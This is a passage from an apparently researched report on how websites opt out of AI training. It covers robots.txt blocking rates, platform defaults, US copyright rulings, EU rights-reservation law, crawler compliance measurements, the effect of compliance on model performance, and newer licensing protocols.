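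Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that more than 20% of the tokens gathered before 2024 in the same collection came from pages that sites had blocked Common Crawl from accessing by August 2025. They sampled only from the million most visited sites, where blocking is more common, so the gap between 8% and 20% doesn't show how fast restrictions grew.

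Most other researchers have counted sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also did this for the whole top million. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* covers 11,100 popular landing pages, and IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* comes from a standards body for the news industry. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites under five European country domains. Their results range from under 1% to nearly 40%:

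| Source | Sites | Date | Share that opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Random sample | April 2024 | 3.4% (any tracked crawler) |
| Longpre and colleagues | Top 2,000 by tokens | April 2024 | 26.5% (any tracked crawler) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Million most visited | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | 10.6% (GPTBot) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Thousand most visited | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | 25.2% (GPTBot) |
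| Zyte | Popular landing pages | 2026 | 12.7% (a named AI crawler) |
| IPTC | Sites it crawls | 2026 | 38.1% (GPTBot) |
| Lawenda | German domains (.de) | October 2026 | 0.70% (any AI opt-out) |
| Lawenda | Czech domains (.cz) | October 2026 | 3.82% (any AI opt-out) |

Popularity accounts for much of this range. Lawenda found that sites on a list of popular domains opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites in the same country. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, gets its headline figure of "four in 10" by adding the 27.2% of sites it counts as blocking all crawlers. That share is hard to reconcile with Lawenda's data, where the national rates are between 1.19% and 4.03% with blanket blocks included. Zyte may be counting partial blocks.

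Many of the sites inclined to block AI crawlers seem to have done so early. Calvano counted sites in the HTTP Archive, a monthly crawl that now covers about 12 million. The number of sites with a rule for GPTBot rose from zero to 578,000 between August and November 2023. For 2025, Calvano reports over 560,000 sites with rules for GPTBot, ClaudeBot and several others. ClaudeBot had started at 2,382 sites in December 2023, so much of the later growth seems to come from administrators adding names to existing lists. These additions don't raise the share of restricted tokens, because a site's tokens already count as restricted once it blocks one crawler.

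News publishers show a similar pattern. *Consent in Crisis* cites Ben Welsh's June 2024 count, which found that more than 53% of 1,164 news publishers blocked GPTBot. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that fewer than 60% of the top 500 block AI crawlers. The lists differ, but blocking seems to have grown more slowly than the forecast of 7–11 points for the head sample implied, since half of the top sites are news sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that reputable news sites kept expanding their rules up to May 2025, while misinformation sites mostly did not.

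As the lists grew, the differences between companies shrank. In IPTC's count, 38.1% of sites block GPTBot and 37.5% block ClaudeBot. Sites also still block the unrecognized names, with 34.2% blocking "anthropic-ai".

Site owners don't always make these choices themselves. Lawenda matched robots.txt files to the templates of website platforms and found that 78% of the Czech opt-outs came from platform and hosting defaults. Nearly all of these came from Shoptet, an online-shop platform that added a line refusing AI training to its template in August or September 2026. Shop owners can change the setting, but about 60% of Czech Shoptet shops carry the line. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. On platforms where owners must switch on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% do. Forecasters can't predict a software update like Shoptet's from past trends, and auditors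 who count the resulting opt-outs as thousands of separate refusals will overstate how many owners made a decision.

The list of sites can also bias the result in the other direction. Lawenda compared Slovak sites found through Common Crawl with a random sample from the official registry of Slovak domains. The opt-out rate was 2.94% on the Common Crawl list and 4.30% in the registry sample, because sites that block CCBot tend to drop out of Common Crawl. *Consent in Crisis* largely avoided this problem, since its three corpora predate GPTBot and the blocking that followed. An auditor who draws a new sample from a recent crawl would miss many of the sites that opted out.

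## Whether licenses and opt-outs are binding, obeyed and costly

Both audits counted written preferences about how data may be used. Whether a developer breaks the law by ignoring one depends on the country, the kind of data and several questions that courts have not settled.

### Datasets made for training

In the United States, people may use copyrighted work without permission if the use is fair. Courts decide this case by case, partly by looking at the purpose of the new use and its effect on the market for the original. Mahari and colleagues argued in 2023 that fair use is less likely to protect someone who trains on a purpose-made dataset than someone who trains on scraped web pages. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

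1. A developer who assembles training data makes copies, and copying protected text requires either permission or an exception.
2. Fair use is a plausible exception for scraped text. A reporter writes an article to inform readers, whereas a developer uses it to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The purposes differ, and the model may do little harm to the article's sales.
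3. The creators of a fine-tuning dataset intend it for training models, so a developer who trains on it uses it for its original purpose.
4. Fair use is therefore less likely to apply, and the developer needs the creators' permission. The license sets the terms of that permission.

If this is right, the licenses in the 2023 audit carry more legal weight in the United States than the website restrictions in the 2024 one.

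Dataset creators may own little of what they publish. The Stanford researchers' license for SQuAD, for example, can't grant or withhold rights in the dataset's Wikipedia paragraphs. Mahari and colleagues note that American law may also protect a dataset as a compilation, and that the EU has a separate database right.

It is also unclear whether a trained model is a "derivative" or "adapted" work, the terms standard licenses use to set conditions on later versions. If it is not, a developer could perhaps train on share-alike data and release the model on any terms, though she would still have copied the data.

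OpenAI's ban on competing models is a contract term, so it may not bind a start-up that only downloads examples someone else generated with ChatGPT. OpenAI could claim copyright infringement or unfair competition against the start-up, but the copyright claim would depend on whether OpenAI owns any copyright in its models' output. Mahari and colleagues leave these questions open.

### Rulings in the United States

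A case with similar facts reached a federal appeals court in 2026. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from opinions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) writes that a contractor produced ROSS's training data, about 25,000 memos that each contained a question and four to six passages labeled by how well they answered it. The contractor's writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes.

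The trial court found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed. It held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS hoped to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

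The ruling supports one part of the 2023 argument more than the other. Like dataset annotations, headnotes are short texts added to existing material, in this case judicial opinions in which Thomson Reuters claims no copyright. The court accepted that the company could still own the headnotes. But its editors wrote them mainly for lawyers, although Thomson Reuters had also trained its own search tool on them. The court also ruled against ROSS as a would-be competitor, and a university group that gives its dataset away has no comparable business to protect.

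Rightsholders and advocates of open access read the decision differently. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not cover wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The doctrine also matters for datasets, since many annotations are very short, such as SQuAD's one-word answer about precipitation. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested in such cases almost immediately.

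Two trial judges ruled on generative models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on copyrighted books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports a $1.5 billion settlement, approved in July 2026. The case is a good argument for keeping provenance records, because the outcome depended heavily on where Anthropic had obtained its copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions rested on their particular facts. It adds that the US Copyright Office likewise said in May 2025 that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not.

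There is less evidence on whether website restrictions are binding. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that robots.txt is not legally enforceable, and that terms of service, which most crawlers ignore, may offer some means of enforcement. The closest recent appellate decision concerns an AI agent that shops for its users, and it has little bearing on crawling for training data. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a retailer had won a preliminary injunction against the agent, whose developer had chosen not to identify it in the user-agent name. A federal appeals court set the injunction aside in August 2026.

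### European rules on opt-outs

Opt-outs have a firmer legal basis in the European Union. A 2019 directive lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For online content, the directive lists "machine-readable means" as one appropriate way to reserve it. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

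Neither law says exactly what a valid reservation looks like, and national versions differ. Lawenda notes that Germany requires a machine-readable form, Poland also asks for metadata, and Slovakia sets no requirement of form. Courts have given several answers:

| Court | Date | View |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court | September 2024 | A disclaimer in ordinary language may be machine-readable (a remark that did not decide the case) |
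| Amsterdam District Court | October 2024 | A robots.txt file that excludes only certain AI crawlers is not enough |
| Budapest Court of Appeal | December 2024 | Robots.txt is a machine-readable objection (in a case about a search engine) |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court | December 2025 | Whether ordinary language is enough is disputed |

Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the Hamburg case for September 2026 and had not decided it by October. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a language model involves reproduction and whether the data-mining exception covers it. That case was also still pending in October.

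The outcome could change what the 2024 audit means for a developer in Europe. If other courts follow the Amsterdam court, a website that blocks only GPTBot may not have reserved its rights, although the audit counts its tokens as restricted. If courts accept opt-outs written in ordinary language, the terms of service that cover about 45% of C4's tokens will matter much more. Courts also haven't settled whether a default set by a web platform, such as Shoptet's, counts as the rightsholder's own decision.

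The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a copyright chapter whose signatories commit to following robots.txt. Lawenda points out that signing does not amount to compliance with copyright law. Rights reservations in other appropriate forms also remain effective. The European Commission began consulting on a list of accepted protocols in December 2025 but had not published one by October 2026.

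The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, providers list the top 10% of scraped domains by volume, with a lighter rule for small companies. This would give auditors something close to a head sample for commercial models, whose training data is otherwise mostly secret.

### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested obedience on a busy website at an American university. They installed four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first was the site's usual file, and the next asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages. The third opened only one section of the site to most crawlers, and the last closed everything to them. (Eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two.)

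The researchers then calculated the share of each crawler's requests that robots.txt allowed. Crawlers may always fetch robots.txt itself, so a crawler that fetched nothing else scored 100%.

| Crawler | Company | Main use | One section open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | 30.5% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | 100% | 100% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | Training | 0% | 2.8% |
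| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Answering a user | 13.1% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | AI search | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | AI search | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | AI search | 90.0% | 20.2% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers obeyed robots.txt when it closed the whole site, the kind of restriction that *Consent in Crisis* counts. ByteDance's crawler did not, and the company had not promised that it would. With the site closed, average compliance was 77% for training crawlers, 35% for AI search crawlers, and 100% for assistants that fetch pages to answer a user's question. GPTBot and ChatGPT-User complied much less when one section was open, perhaps because they had not yet read the new file. On other sites, where the rules did not change, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked robots.txt at least once a week.

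These results come from one website in early 2025 and cover only crawlers that gave a name. Impostors may account for some of the apparent disobedience. Software that doesn't identify itself as a crawler is a larger problem. Headless browsers, which are ordinary browsers that a program runs without a screen, scored 1% on the closed site, and a website owner usually can't tell whether one is collecting training data.

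The distinction between crawling to train models and crawling to answer users is becoming more important, because an auditor who tracks only training crawlers will miss a growing part of what AI companies take from websites. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites network data in which crawling triggered by users grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 6.5% of the million most visited sites block ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users, while 10.6% block GPTBot, which collects training data. Either website owners object less often to crawling for users, or they have paid it less attention.

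A site's text may end up in a corpus even if every crawler obeys the site's block. Fan and colleagues searched for passages of 50 consecutive words or tokens that also appear in New York Times articles. They found such passages in 0.354% of the documents in their full corpus and in 0.267% after removing every site that blocked AI crawlers, a drop of about a quarter. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished.

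### What compliance costs

Longpre and colleagues warned that obeying the new restrictions would leave developers with less text, older text and a narrower range of sources. News sites, forums and social media were adding restrictions fastest, so a crawl that obeyed them would contain a larger share of company pages and online shops.

Fan and colleagues tested part of this warning by training two small models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, on 100 billion tokens. One used the full FineWeb-Edu corpus, and the other used a version without opted-out sites, which was 8% smaller. Averaged over ten standard tests, the full-corpus model scored 42.5 and the other scored 42.8. A third model, trained without opted-out sites or articles from 1,158 news publishers, scored 42.6.

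The compliant model's slight lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, on which it scored 5.3 points higher. Without that test, it trails slightly, by 0.3 points. It was noticeably worse at questions based on tables and lists and at spotting false claims written to mislead a model.

Medicine was the clearest exception. The researchers took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Adding those sites raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a test of health and science claims. The biomedical research score did not improve in a shorter version of the experiment, so the evidence is only suggestive.

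Adding news back did not improve answers about Reuters articles published after October 2021, but this is a weak test of whether a model can keep up with current events. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and Fan and colleagues don't know whether the gap grows with size. They still recommend that developers follow robots.txt.

Some developers already do so at a larger scale. The Apertus team lost more English than multilingual text when it applied AI-crawler blocks to old crawls, according to *Apertus* (2025). The Common Pile, which researchers led by the nonprofit EleutherAI released in June 2025, is stricter and contains only text that is openly licensed or in the public domain, eight terabytes in all. Two seven-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. This shows that open text is enough to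 train a useful model, but the Llama models were about two years old by then, so it doesn't show that open text is enough for a leading one.

The harm to archives and researchers may be harder to avoid. AI developers and academics both use Common Crawl's archive, and 9.5% of the million most visited sites block its crawler, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. Some site owners block it without specifically choosing to, because Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic, offers customers a ready-made robots.txt that blocks Common Crawl along with AI companies. In Lawenda's random sample of Slovak domains, 47 sites used this file, and 46 of them were missing from Common Crawl's recent lists.

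In April 2024, sites supplying 3.2% of the tokens in C4's head sample blocked the Internet Archive. Longpre and colleagues relied on the Archive's old copies for their study, so if more sites block it, later auditors will have trouble reconstructing how consent changed.

### Replacements for robots.txt

Longpre and colleagues argued that website owners need a way to state which uses they accept without having to name every crawler. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which codified robots.txt in 2022, set up a working group in early 2025 to agree on a vocabulary for expressing these preferences. Companies and other groups have also produced their own formats.

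Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in September 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that can allow search and refuse AI training, which is much closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Lawenda found that Content Signals accounts for 81% of Czech opt-outs and 75% of Slovak ones, almost entirely because of Shoptet's default. In Germany, Hungary and Poland, most opt-outs still name crawlers. An older format, the TDM Reservation Protocol, was designed for the European rule, but it is the main signal in fewer than 2% of opt-outs in each of the five countries. It comes from a community group at W3C, the web standards body, and is not on track to become an official standard.

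Uptake is low when owners have to act. For example, only 0.19% of live Squarespace sites use the platform's AI setting. Lawenda suggests that platforms could instead ask owners to choose when they set up a site. This would probably reach fewer sites than a default, but a developer or court could more easily treat the answer as the owner's choice.

All of these signals depend on crawlers' cooperation. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether they want it to block AI crawlers, which it does in its own network before requests reach the site. These blocks don't appear in robots.txt, so audits that rely on it will increasingly understate how much of the web is closed to AI crawlers.

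Many publishers want payment more than they want to keep crawlers out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some news outlets blocked all the popular AI crawlers except one, whose owner had a licensing deal with the outlets. *terms.txt* (2026) describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system" and proposes a protocol for both consent and compensation. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing "pay per crawl", a service that denies a page to any crawler that doesn't pay the site's price. That September, a group of web companies and publishers launched Really Simple Licensing, which lets sites publish machine-readable license terms and prices.

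According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare describes a market in which small publishers must either allow AI training or become harder to find. Payment would give them another option, but it may also favor the richest developers. OpenAI can pay for pages that a university or nonprofit archive can't afford, so researchers who defend open access have reason to want free or cheaper terms for non-commercial use. Such terms would work only if sites could tell an archive from a company, and the name in a user-agent field is easy to fake.
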